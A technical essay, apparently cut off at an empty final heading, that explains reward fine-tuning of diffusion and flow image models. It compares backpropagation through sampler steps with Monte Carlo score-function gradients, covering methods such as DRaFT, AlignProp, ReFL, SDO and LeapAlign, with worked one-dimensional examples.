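# Why backpropagating rewards through diffusion samplers is hard, and the Monte Carlo alternatives

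## Fine-tuning a diffusion model against a reward

Diffusion models generate an image, a video or a molecule by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Most recent image and video generators are flow-matching models, which are closely related but have a slightly different training target. Developers pretrain both kinds on large collections of examples so that their samples resemble the training data.

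Samples often need to do more than resemble the training data. An image should also match its prompt and please the person who asked for it, and a candidate drug should bind to its target protein. Reward fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a pretrained generator so that its samples score higher on a numerical reward, while keeping it close to what it learned in pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods and treats most of them as forms of reinforcement learning. They all face the same difficulty, which is that the generator takes dozens of steps but the reward is a single number computed from the final sample. Some methods backpropagate the reward through the steps, or differentiate a function that predicts it. Others run the sampler to the end and learn from the rewards they observe.

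### The sampler as a chain of Gaussian steps

Write x_0 for a clean sample and x_T for pure noise. The sampler is the chain of denoising steps that leads from one to the other. It draws x_T from a standard normal distribution and then repeats

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t ε_t, with ε_t ~ N(0, I),

until t reaches 0. Here μ_θ comes from a neural network with weights θ, σ_t is a preset noise size, and ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step is thus a draw from a Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t². The density of a single step is easy to compute. The density of the finished sample is not, because it adds up every path that could have led there.

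A flow model's network predicts a velocity, which the sampler normally follows deterministically from noise to image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity to compensate, so that each step becomes a Gaussian draw but the distribution at every noise level stays the same. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) puts flow and diffusion models into one notation, because a flow model's velocity and a diffusion model's noise prediction are both simple functions of the score, the gradient of the log density of x_t. Most of what holds for one kind of model therefore carries over to the other.

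For training, developers make noisy states from clean ones. A common recipe in flow models is x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tε, where t runs continuously from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and a step of the sampler then moves from t to a slightly smaller value. Many different clean samples could have produced the same x_t. Their average is the Tweedie estimate, which for this recipe, as *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) derives, equals

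E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + t² ∇log p_t(x_t)) / (1−t).

A network trained to denoise with squared error converges to exactly this average, so a pretrained model can supply the estimate in one evaluation, without finishing the sampling. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the estimate as the average over all plausible clean signals. This average need not be a plausible image itself, and early in sampling it is usually a blur.

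We can compute these quantities by hand in a one-dimensional example where the clean data follow N(0, 1), using the recipe above. Given x_t, the clean sample is normal. Its mean is the Tweedie estimate m_t = (1−t)x_t / ((1−t)² + t²), and its variance is c_t = t² / ((1−t)² + t²). At t = 0.5, m_t = x_t and c_t = 0.5.

### Rewards for finished samples

Many image rewards come from human votes. People pick between two images for the same prompt, and a network is trained to output a score r that fits their choices. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer image A to image B is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B) (*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, 2026). A difference of 1 corresponds to people preferring A about 73% of the time. Only differences matter, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary. *AutoRubric-T2I*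 (2026) lists PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 among the main models of this type. The datasets have become large, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators.

Other rewards are calculated by explicit rules. To reward legible text, Liu and colleagues read the words in the image, count the edits N_e needed to turn them into the requested string of N_ref characters, and use max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0) as the reward. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" scores 0.75. For object counts, they use 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three cats instead of four also scores 0.75. In chemistry, the reward may be a docking score, which is a program's estimate of how well a molecule fits and binds to a protein. A preference model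 has derivatives because it is a neural network, but an edit distance has no useful ones, and a docking program may not provide any.

All these scorers expect a finished sample. A preference model is trained on clean images, a half-denoised sign has no letters to compare, and a noisy cloud of atoms is not yet a molecule that could dock. Sampling is therefore usually described as a decision process. The state is x_t together with the time and the prompt, the action is the choice of x_{t−1}, and the policy is the Gaussian step. The reward is r(x_0) at the last step and zero at every other step. Unusually for a decision process, only the reward is unknown, because the action becomes the next state. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a separate notion of action is superfluous and describes fine-tuning directly as reshaping the pretrained steps.

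### The KL-penalised objective and the tilted target

Maximising the reward alone invites trouble. *AutoRubric-T2I* describes generators that raise their scores through brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring what the prompt asked for, and Liu and colleagues found that training on PickScore without a penalty made the images for a prompt collapse towards one another. This is reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The usual safeguard is to charge the generator for moving away from the reference model, the pretrained generator from which fine-tuning starts:

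maximise E_p[r(x_0)] − α KL(p ‖ p_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p/p_ref). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The KL strength α weights this divergence against the reward, so the reward dominates when α is small.

This problem has an exact solution. Define the tilted target as

p_tilt(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r(x)/α)].

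Following the derivation in *Timestep Weighting* (2026), take the logarithm of p/p_tilt and average it under p. The result is KL(p ‖ p_tilt) = KL(p ‖ p_ref) − E_p[r]/α + log Z. Multiplying by α and rearranging turns the objective into

α log Z − α KL(p ‖ p_tilt).

The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p_tilt. The best generator therefore samples from the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/α). Adding a constant to the reward does not change p_tilt, since Z absorbs the constant.

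In the one-dimensional example, let the reward be r(x) = −(x−2)²/2, which peaks at 2, and let α = 0.1. The factor exp(r/α) is a Gaussian bump centred on 2 with precision (inverse variance) 10, and the reference is centred on 0 with precision 1. Precisions add when Gaussians multiply, so the tilted target is normal with variance 1/11 and mean 20/11, about 1.82. The average reward rises from −2.5 under the reference to −0.06 under the target, whose KL divergence from the reference is about 2.4. A reward difference of 1 between two points multiplies their density ratio by e^10, roughly 22,000. With α = 1, the target would instead have mean 1 and variance 1/2.

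The KL between finished samples can't be computed in practice, so training penalises each step instead. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the penalty for a step is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²). Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that the sum of these penalties measures the divergence between whole paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between finished samples. Training can therefore penalise a generator for changes to intermediate steps that leave its output the same. The two divergences are equal at the optimum, provided the starting noise is optimised too. Uehara and colleagues prove that the per-step objective then yields exactly the tilted target, and that, given a finished sample, the tilted sampler has the same distribution over noisy histories as the reference.

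The proviso matters because most implementations do not change the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the solution is then biased away from the tilted target whenever the final sample depends on the starting noise. If the sampler adds no noise in its steps, the starting noise determines the outcome, and fine-tuning under the penalised objective cannot change it. They correct the bias with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough noise in the steps to make x_0 independent of x_T. The one-dimensional example assumes such a schedule, so the reference model's completions from x_t follow N(m_t, c_t).

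### Value functions and the optimal step

A sampler that sits at x_t needs to know how promising that state is. The simplest measure is the hard value function, the average final reward E[r(x_0) | x_t]. The KL-penalised problem calls for a different one, the soft value function

v_t(x_t) = α log E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t],

where the average runs over the reference model's completions from x_t. At t = 0 there is nothing left to complete, and v_0 = r.

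The soft value appears as soon as one solves the problem backwards. Suppose v_{t−1} is the best achievable reward-to-go from each next state, meaning the final reward less the KL costs still to come. Then the sampler at x_t should pick the distribution of x_{t−1} that maximises the average of v_{t−1} minus α times the KL from the reference step. That is the problem of the previous section in miniature, with v_{t−1} in the role of the reward, and it has the same solution:

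p_opt(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) / exp(v_t(x_t)/α).

The optimal step is the reference step reweighted by exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α). Its normaliser gives the recursion exp(v_t(x_t)/α) = E_ref[exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) | x_t], and unrolling this to t = 0 recovers the definition of v_t.

The two value functions can differ a great deal. In the example,

hard value = −((m_t − 2)² + c_t)/2,

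soft value = −α(m_t − 2)² / (2(α + c_t)) − (α/2) log(1 + c_t/α).

At t = 0.5 and x_t = 0, the hard value is −2.25 and the soft value is about −0.42. The soft value is higher because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best completions, which a steered sampler can still reach with a moderate KL divergence. The slope is 2 for the hard value and 1/3 for the soft one. Tilting the reference distribution at t = 0.5 by the soft value gives a normal distribution with mean 10/11 and variance 3/11, exactly the distribution produced by adding noise to the tilted target. Tilting by the hard value gives a mean of 1.67, far too close to the reward's peak. The two values converge when rewards vary little relative to α. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) relies on this agreement to leading order and trains a network on the hard value because that training was more stable.

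Sampling from the reweighted step exactly is usually impractical, as Yang and colleagues note, since v_{t−1} can have any shape. For small steps there is a shortcut. Over the short distance that one step covers, v is nearly a straight line with slope ∇v, so the reweighting multiplies a Gaussian by exp(∇v·x_{t−1}/α). Completing the square shows that the product is again a Gaussian, with the same variance and the mean

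μ_opt ≈ μ_ref + σ_t² ∇v/α.

So the whole correction is a shift along the value gradient, the derivative of the value function with respect to the noisy state. For a step in the example that lands at t = 0.5 with reference mean 0 and variance 0.02, the rule gives a shift of 0.067, and exact reweighting gives 0.065. For a coarse step with variance 0.3, the rule gives 1.0 and exact reweighting gives 0.67, so the approximation depends on taking many small steps. It becomes exact as the step size goes to zero, and *WTF?!* (2026) cites the classical result that a memoryless process steered this way ends in the tilted target distribution.

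*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same fact in terms of scores, with the optimal score equal to the reference score plus ∇v_t/α. The paper shows that many fine-tuning methods with very different derivations all train the network towards this sum and differ mainly in how they estimate the value gradient ∇v_t. The exact gradient is infeasible to compute for an image model because it involves an average over all completions of x_t.

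### Two ways to differentiate an expected reward

Training needs the derivative of an average reward with respect to the weights θ, and the average is over samples that themselves depend on θ. Two identities deal with this. If one can write the sample as a differentiable function x_θ(ε) of noise whose distribution is fixed, the derivative moves inside the average:

∇_θ E[r(x)] = E[∇_θ r(x_θ(ε))].

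An estimate built on this is first-order: it uses derivatives of the reward. Other names for it are the pathwise and the reparameterised gradient. The alternative differentiates the probability of the sample:

∇_θ E[r(x)] = E[(r(x) − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(x)].

This follows from ∇p = p ∇log p. The baseline b can be any constant, since ∇log p averages to zero. The resulting zeroth-order estimate, also called the score-function gradient or REINFORCE, uses only reward values. The density p_θ(x_0) of a finished sample is intractable, but one can replace its logarithm with the sum of the log-densities of the individual Gaussian steps. The derivative of each log-density is (ε_t/σ_t) times the derivative of μ_θ, so the estimator multiplies the final reward by noise the sampler has already drawn.

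*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) compares such estimators by their bias, their variance and the computation they require. An estimator is unbiased if its estimates average to the true gradient, and its variance measures how widely those estimates scatter. Using more samples reduces the variance but not the bias.

Consider a one-step generator x = θ + ε with ε ~ N(0, 1), keep the reward −(x−2)²/2, and set θ = 0. The true derivative of the average reward is 2. The first-order estimate from one sample is 2 − ε, which has mean 2 and variance 1. The zeroth-order estimate without a baseline, r(x)ε, also has mean 2, but its variance is 21.75. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline lowers the variance to 10.5 without changing the mean. Even with the baseline, the zeroth-order estimate needs about ten times as many samples as the first-order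 one for the same precision.

The first-order estimate looked good here because the function was smooth. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its derivative is zero at practically every sample, so the first-order estimate is zero with no variance, even though the true gradient is positive. The zeroth-order estimate remains unbiased.

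### Which derivatives each method needs

Backpropagation through the sampler applies the first-order formula to the whole chain, so it needs the derivative of r at the finished sample but no value function. The sampling steps are already differentiable, though carrying derivatives through all of them takes memory and multiplies many Jacobians. Guidance by a value function adds the push σ_t² ∇v/α during sampling, so it needs a soft value function that is differentiable in x_t at every noise level. In one passage on guidance, Uehara and colleagues write as if direct reward backpropagation also needed differentiable soft value functions. Their chapter on backpropagation correctly says that the reward must be differentiable, or else one must first train a differentiable substitute for it.

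Neither condition implies the other. If the reward in the one-dimensional example were 1 for x ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise, backpropagation would get a zero derivative from practically every sample. Yet for any t above 0 the soft value would be α log(1 + (e^{1/α} − 1)Φ((m_t − 2)/√c_t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a smooth function of x_t with a useful slope, because averaging over completions smooths out the jump. Conversely, a differentiable preference model provides the reward gradient that backpropagation needs, but it does not directly evaluate a half-noisy image. That requires learning or approximating v_t.

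PPO and reward-weighted maximum likelihood need neither derivative. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that applies the zeroth-order formula in small, limited updates. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood retrains the generator to imitate sampled steps, with weights proportional to exp(r/α). Both methods generate a finished sample, score it, and differentiate only the log-probabilities of the Gaussian steps with respect to θ. PPO may use a learned value function as a baseline, but the baseline uses only the function's output, not its slope. Either method can therefore use a docking program that returns only a number as its reward.

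## Differentiating the reward through every sampling step

Because preference models and sampling steps are differentiable, standard software can compute the gradient of a finished image's score with respect to the generator's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Both methods use this gradient to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. Although the gradient is exact for each image, both groups got better results when they dropped part of it.

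### The chain rule written out

Hold the sampler's noise fixed, so that x_0 depends only on θ. The weights enter T times, because the same network computes every step. A small change in θ alters the output of step t directly, by ∂μ_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ, and every later step transforms that alteration. Write J_s = ∂x_{s−1}/∂x_s for the Jacobian of the step that starts from x_s. Adding up the contributions gives

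dr(x_0)/dθ = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ∇r(x_0)ᵀ J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1} ∂μ_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ.

The term from the final denoising step (t = 1) contains no Jacobians, and the term from the first step (t = T) contains T−1. The formulas in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) and *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) each have one Jacobian too many, as you can see by applying them to a chain with a single step.

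A flow model usually samples with Euler steps, x_{t−1} = x_t − h_t v_θ(x_t, t), where v_θ is the velocity and h_t the step size. Each factor is then J_t = I − h_t ∂v_θ/∂x_t. For a sampler with only two steps, the sum is

dx_0/dθ = −h_1 ∂v_θ(x_1)/∂θ − h_2 ∂v_θ(x_2)/∂θ + h_1h_2 (∂v_θ(x_1)/∂x_1)(∂v_θ(x_2)/∂θ).

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the last term the nested gradient. It measures the first step's effect on the result through the second step's input. With 50 steps, almost all terms in the expansion are nested.

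Backpropagation starts with the vector λ_0 = ∇r(x_0) and works from the clean end towards the noise, computing λ_t = J_tᵀλ_{t−1} at each step without building the Jacobian J_t. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so each Jacobian would have 268 million entries. The vector λ_t is the derivative of the final reward with respect to x_t. Its average over the noise of the remaining steps is the gradient of the hard value function under the current sampler. Full backpropagation therefore estimates a value gradient at every step from one rollout, and Lee and colleagues accordingly class full DRaFT as an unbiased first-order estimator.

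### Activation memory and checkpointing

Multiplying by J_tᵀ requires the activations of step t, the outputs of every network layer at that step. The software normally keeps them in memory from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB for a single step. A chain of 50 steps would therefore take about 1 TB.

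To reduce memory use, they first applied LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to each linear layer. This cut the trainable parameters from 800 million to about 800,000 and halved the memory to 512 GB. Gradient checkpointing then reduced it to 15 GB, which let the whole chain fit on one GPU.

Checkpointing saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them. During sampling it stores only the state x_t at each step, which takes about 3 MB for 50 steps. During the backward pass it reloads x_1, reruns the network to rebuild that step's activations, uses and discards them, then repeats the process for x_2 and so on. A 50-step sampler therefore needs 100 forward evaluations instead of 50, along with the usual 50 backward passes. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that their training steps took about twice the processing. For differentiable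 chains in general, Metz and colleagues give memory proportional to N for N steps, or √N with checkpointing. Diffusion samplers do better than √N because the state passed between steps is much smaller than the activations inside a step.

Memory is tight for video generators even with checkpointing, because the reward model and the decoder that turns the compressed video into pixels need activations too. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) describes fine-tuning a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters against a vision-language model with 7 billion. Besides checkpointing every step, the method uses a lighter decoder and passes only 10 of the 49 frames to the reward model. Training ran on 16 GPUs with 80 GB each, at one video per GPU. Checkpointing made it possible to backpropagate through the full chain, but the paper reports faster and better optimisation with a shorter one. Dou and colleagues point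 out that other ways of saving memory, such as reversible networks and adjoint methods, also take extra time. For a team that uses checkpointing, the drawback of a long chain is therefore mostly computing time.

### Products of fifty Jacobians

Checkpointing saves memory but doesn't change the gradient, which can still explode or vanish. If each of fifty Jacobians stretches some direction by a factor of 1.1, together they stretch it by about 117. If the factor is 0.9, they shrink it to about 0.005 of its original length. The terms for the early, noisy steps dominate the gradient sum in the first case and almost vanish in the second. Both are problems because the early steps largely determine what an image shows. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their fine-tuned weights in only the early steps, the content of the image changed, whereas the late steps controlled fine detail.

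Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others. According to Metz and colleagues, the product of the Jacobians tends to grow exponentially if many of their eigenvalues exceed 1 in absolute value. This is only a rule of thumb because the Jacobians differ from step to step, and a guaranteed bound requires their largest singular values.

In an Euler sampler, the growth or shrinkage of the gradient depends on how sharply the velocity varies with x along the path, and dividing the same path into finer steps makes little difference. With 50 steps of size 0.02, a factor of 1.1 per step means that the velocity Jacobian has an eigenvalue of −5. Halving the step size lowers the factor to 1.05, and 100 such factors multiply to about 132. As the steps get finer, the product approaches e^5, or about 148. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and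 colleagues, 2026) states that gradients can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of chained steps. That holds when the added steps extend the backward path through more of a given sampler, but not when they only divide the same path more finely.

*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the loss gradients of a recurrent neural network inevitably diverge if its states settle on a chaotic attractor, a bounded region in which neighbouring paths separate exponentially fast. Like a diffusion sampler, a recurrent network applies one function repeatedly, but the theorem describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit. A diffusion sampler stops after a fixed number of steps, so whether its gradients become too large has to be measured.

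### Why an exact gradient can be useless

Gradients from different noise draws may disagree so much that their average is unusable. This is more serious than a large gradient, which an optimiser can rescale. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *PIPPS* on a standard control task in which a cart must swing a pole upright. An episode lasted 30 steps, about as many as an image sampler takes. They simulated 1,000 episodes with fixed random seeds and moved the controller's parameters along a line. The first-order gradient was accurate at one end of the line, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, where they estimated that an accurate value would take some 400 million episodes.

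The true objective, averaged over all possible noise, was smooth along the whole line. The zeroth-order gradient and finite differences with a step wide enough to ignore the fine jaggedness independently showed this. For any fixed set of seeds, however, the average return was jagged, and the first-order gradient was the exact slope of that jagged function. Parmas and colleagues call this the curse of chaos. Gradient clipping caps the length of each update but does not solve the problem, because the direction is also close to random.

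Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated walking robot, in learned optimisers and in a simulation of packed disks. For the robot, averaging over seeds gave a smooth loss, but the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Backpropagation through 400 steps never produced a useful gait, despite extensive tuning, while PPO learned the task easily. The failure depended on the region of parameter space. When they multiplied the robot's initial network weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed near 1 and the gradients stayed moderate. The disk simulation was chaotic from a random start but well behaved near a stable packing.

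A generator can show the same behaviour in one dimension. Suppose the clean data form two equal clusters centred on −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5, and an exact deterministic flow maps a standard normal z to a data point x_0. Paths cannot cross in one dimension, so the flow sends each quantile of the noise to the same quantile of the data. Its slope dx_0/dz is therefore the noise density at z divided by the data density at x_0. The slope is 0.80 at the centre of a cluster and about 1,490 at z = 0, where neighbouring paths separate towards different clusters.

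We now add a parameter θ that shifts the noise, and let the reward be r(x) = x. At θ = 0 the true derivative of the average reward is 1.89. With one sample, the first-order estimate is the slope, which has variance 254, and the zeroth-order estimate is x_0 z, which has variance 3.3. The first-order estimate is therefore 77 times less efficient here, whereas it was about ten times more efficient in the smooth one-step example of the previous section. Only 1.6% of the noise draws have a slope above 10, but they account for 39% of the true derivative, and a batch of 30 samples has a 62% chance of containing none of them. Halving the width of the clusters raises the slope at z = 0 to about 2 × 10^13 but barely changes the true derivative, which becomes 1.74. An image generator that has to produce one of several layouts plausibly has similar boundaries between them.

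### When reward values give the better estimate

The zeroth-order estimate avoids this problem because it contains no Jacobians of later steps. Suppose the reward lies between −B and B, and one step adds Gaussian noise of size σ in each of d dimensions. The zeroth-order estimate of the gradient with respect to that step's mean is rε/σ, and its mean square is at most B²d/σ². The first-order estimate is λ_{t−1}, which contains the product of all later Jacobians. Both estimates have the same mean, so the one with the smaller mean square has the smaller variance. For B = 1, σ = 0.1 and the 16,384 dimensions of a Stable Diffusion state, the square root of the bound is 1,280. The zeroth-order estimate is therefore guaranteed to have the smaller variance only when the root-mean-square length of the backpropagated gradients is above 1,280.

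The bound shows two weaknesses of the zeroth-order estimate, its dependence on dimension and its need for noise. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, the estimate loses efficiency by a factor of the dimension. Experiments by Parmas and colleagues show the effect of noise. With ordinary noise, learning from zeroth-order gradients solved one version of the pole task in 96% of runs, against 74% for first-order gradients. When they cut the noise variance to a hundredth of its original value, zeroth-order gradients succeeded in 57% of runs and first-order gradients in 69%. On a low-noise unicycle task, the success rates were 47% for zeroth-order gradients and 80% for first-order gradients. They also combined the two estimates at every step, giving more weight to the one with less variance. This succeeded in 99% of runs on the pole task with ordinary noise, 82% with reduced noise, and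 94% on the unicycle task.

### Full backpropagation in diffusion models

The most direct measurements on diffusion models come from Clark and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps and varied K, the number of final steps through which they backpropagated. Gradient norms grew with K. After 10,000 training steps on the preference score HPSv2, backpropagating through all 50 steps had raised the average score from 0.270 to 0.303, while backpropagating through only the last five had raised it to 0.350. The full gradient therefore improved the score more slowly per training step, and it also required more computation.

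Their other tests suggest that variance was part of the problem. With the full chain, a very strict clipping threshold of 0.001 helped a great deal and a loose one of 1,000 impeded training, whereas for K = 1 the threshold hardly mattered. Strict clipping gives every batch an update of similar length, so a few extreme batches cannot dominate, but the full chain still did worse than the shorter ones. Clark and colleagues also found that for K above 30 the gradient was nearly orthogonal to the gradient for K = 1. That angle alone cannot distinguish random noise, which is nearly orthogonal to any given direction in a high-dimensional space, from a sound gradient whose early steps call for different changes to the weights.

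Recent papers on larger models describe the same two problems. Liang and colleagues, who fine-tune the flow model FLUX.1-dev, write that memory and exploding gradients confine most methods of this kind to steps near the finished image. They add that even two chained steps produce larger gradients than one. Wang and colleagues, who work with FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a FLUX.2 model, describe storing all activations as infeasible at that scale. For exploding gradients, they cite Clark and colleagues, who used a much older and smaller model. Dou and colleagues found that keeping the derivative of only one step often gave better results than full backpropagation, and hypothesize that this is because it avoids exploding gradients. The memory requirement of the new models can be calculated directly, but most of the evidence that their gradients explode over a full chain comes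 from earlier work.

### Unstable gradients and over-optimisation

Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a more dramatic failure. Under full backpropagation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image whatever the prompt. They attribute this to reward over-optimisation rather than exploding gradients.

Noisy gradients make the training reward rise slowly or erratically, as it did for the full chain in DRaFT, whereas under over-optimisation the reward keeps rising while the images lose variety or quality. Clipping and larger batches can steady a noisy gradient, but they don't fix over-optimisation, because a more accurate gradient of a flawed reward only makes the model exploit the flaw sooner.

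In AlignProp, Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by backpropagating through a random number of steps. This both weakens the reward's influence and shortens the Jacobian products, so it does not settle which of the two matters. Other experiments show that collapse does not require a long chain. Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score and found that their methods, including those with short backward paths, eventually produced very similar high-reward images. The training curves in *Diffusion-DRF* compare different rewards on the same video generator. With PickScore, quality on a separate benchmark fell below that of the original model early in training. With a reward model trained on human judgements of videos, quality improved at first and declined later. The paper's own reward also led to collapse, but only after about 3,000 training steps.

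## Shortening the backward path

The full reward gradient contains long products of Jacobians, and developers shorten it in several ways. They leave out the terms for early steps, keep those terms but drop their Jacobians, or replace many small steps with a few long ones. Each method saves memory and limits how much the gradient can grow, but also biases it. The usual tool is the stop-gradient operation, also called detaching, which passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives.

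### Training only the last steps

ReFL, introduced with the reward model in *ImageReward* (2023), runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen late step, jumps from there straight to the Tweedie estimate, and scores that estimate. Only the network evaluation that makes the jump receives a gradient. *OneReward* (2025) explains that the step has to be late because partly denoised samples already have distinguishable reward scores by then. According to *ImageReFL* (2025), the random step is typically within the last 10 of 40. ReFL also adds the ordinary pretraining loss to its objective, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

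The reward model therefore scores a prediction the sampler would not have produced. In the one-dimensional example with clean data N(0, 1), the exact deterministic flow takes x_t = 1 at t = 0.5 to a final value of 1.41, but the Tweedie estimate is 1. For x_t = 1 at t = 0.1, the flow gives 1.104 and the Tweedie estimate is 1.098, so the error is small near the end of sampling.

DRaFT-K runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished image, but detaches the state K steps before the end. The gradient terms for the last K steps are exact and include their Jacobians. The bias comes from dropping the terms for earlier steps, which get zero reward guidance in Lee and colleagues' framework. Clark and colleagues found that K = 1 gave the best reward for a given amount of computation.

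DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of the DRaFT-1 (K = 1) gradient by adding a little noise to the finished image n times, denoising each copy in one step, and summing the reward gradients. With n = 2, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1 and needed only around 10% more computation, because generating the image already takes 50 network evaluations. ReFL performed about as well as DRaFT-1, and the two are identical if ReFL always picks the last step.

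These methods also change the early steps. The same network computes every step, so training its weights on the last step also changes its output at the first. The gradient contains no information about whether that change helps.

### Randomising where the gradient stops

For every update, AlignProp draws a new K between 0 and 50, scores the finished image with the reward model, and backpropagates through the last K steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues randomized K because a fixed K favors short-term effects, and they cite earlier work showing that random truncation lengths can reduce this bias.

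Some bias remains, however. A step t steps from the end contributes only when K is at least t, which happens with probability about 1 − t/50. On average, the term for a step halfway through sampling gets about half its full weight, and the term for the first step gets almost none. Dividing each term by its probability of being included would correct this, but AlignProp's formula doesn't include that division. The correction would also scale up the early terms the most, and those have the longest Jacobian products.

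### Training early steps without their Jacobians

Early steps can receive a gradient without a long backward path. For a flow model with N steps, write τ_i for the noise level at state x_i, from τ_N = 1 for pure noise to τ_0 = 0 for the finished image, and let h_i = τ_i − τ_{i−1} be the step size. Adding up all the Euler steps gives

x_0 = x_N − Σ_i h_i v_θ(x_i, τ_i).

If we detach every x_i on the right, the derivative is simply

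dx_0/dθ ≈ −Σ_i h_i ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ.

Every step now has a term, and no term contains a Jacobian of a later step. The terms therefore leave out how later steps respond to earlier changes.

Shortcut Diffusion Optimization (SDO) picks one step of this sum at random for each update. Dou and colleagues derive it from Picard iteration, a parallel sampling method that guesses the whole path and then recomputes all the states from the sum until they stop changing. SDO differentiates only the last of these iterations. Dou and colleagues prove that if each iteration shrinks differences between paths by a factor λ below 1, the gradient error is at most proportional to λ/(1−λ). They argue that λ is small because parallel samplers converge within a few iterations. However, Picard iteration on a finite chain reaches the exact answer after N rounds whether or not it shrinks differences, so convergence alone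 does not establish that λ is below 1.

Detaching inputs can bias the gradient. In the two-cluster example from the previous section, θ shifted the starting noise, the reward was r(x) = x, and the true derivative was 1.89. With all later inputs detached, the computed derivative of x_0 with respect to the starting noise is 1, so the gradient estimate is 1 for every draw. The estimate has no variance but is 47% too small, which a larger learning rate could make up for.

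Suppose the reward rises smoothly from 0 to 1 in a narrow band around x = 0, so that it only distinguishes the two clusters, much as a reward might depend on an image's layout. The true derivative is 0.40, because shifting the noise moves some paths from one cluster to the other. The detached estimate averages only 0.00027, which is about 1,490 times too small. Full backpropagation is correct on average here, but it would return zero for nearly every batch because almost no samples land in the band. The zeroth-order estimate works well, with a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Giving an early step a gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the gradient reflects the step's effect on which cluster a sample ends up in.

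DRTune (2024) also detaches inputs, but trains several steps per update. According to Wang and colleagues, it stops sampling early and scores the Tweedie estimate from that point, so it has both problems: the missing Jacobians and ReFL's inaccurate reward input.

SRPO (2025), which they cite but do not test, can also train noisy steps. It adds known noise to a finished image, has the network remove a small part of it, and removes the rest by arithmetic. The reward model then scores an almost clean image even when the step being trained is very noisy. No gradient passes through later network evaluations, so SRPO, like SDO, ignores how they would respond to a change at the trained step.

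### LeapAlign's two long jumps

LeapAlign, from Liang and colleagues, keeps one of the Jacobians. After an ordinary rollout, it selects two states, x_k and the less noisy x_j, and uses one long jump to connect x_k to x_j and another to connect x_j to the finished image. Each jump uses a single velocity. The gradient has the same form as that of the two-step sampler in the previous section, with step sizes τ_k − τ_j and τ_j, except that a factor below 1 multiplies the nested term.

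A long jump rarely ends at the same state as the many small steps of the real rollout. LeapAlign therefore replaces the value at the end of each jump with the rollout's state but keeps the jump's derivative. The reward model scores the rollout's final image x_0, while the gradient flows through the jump's own endpoint x̂_0, which is the Tweedie estimate from x_j. In the N(0, 1) example, a jump from x_j = 1 at noise level 0.5 ends at 1 and the rollout ends at 1.41, a mismatch of 0.41. The reward gradient is then evaluated at 1.41 but backpropagated through a calculation that produced 1.

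### How FlowBP separates sampling from the backward path

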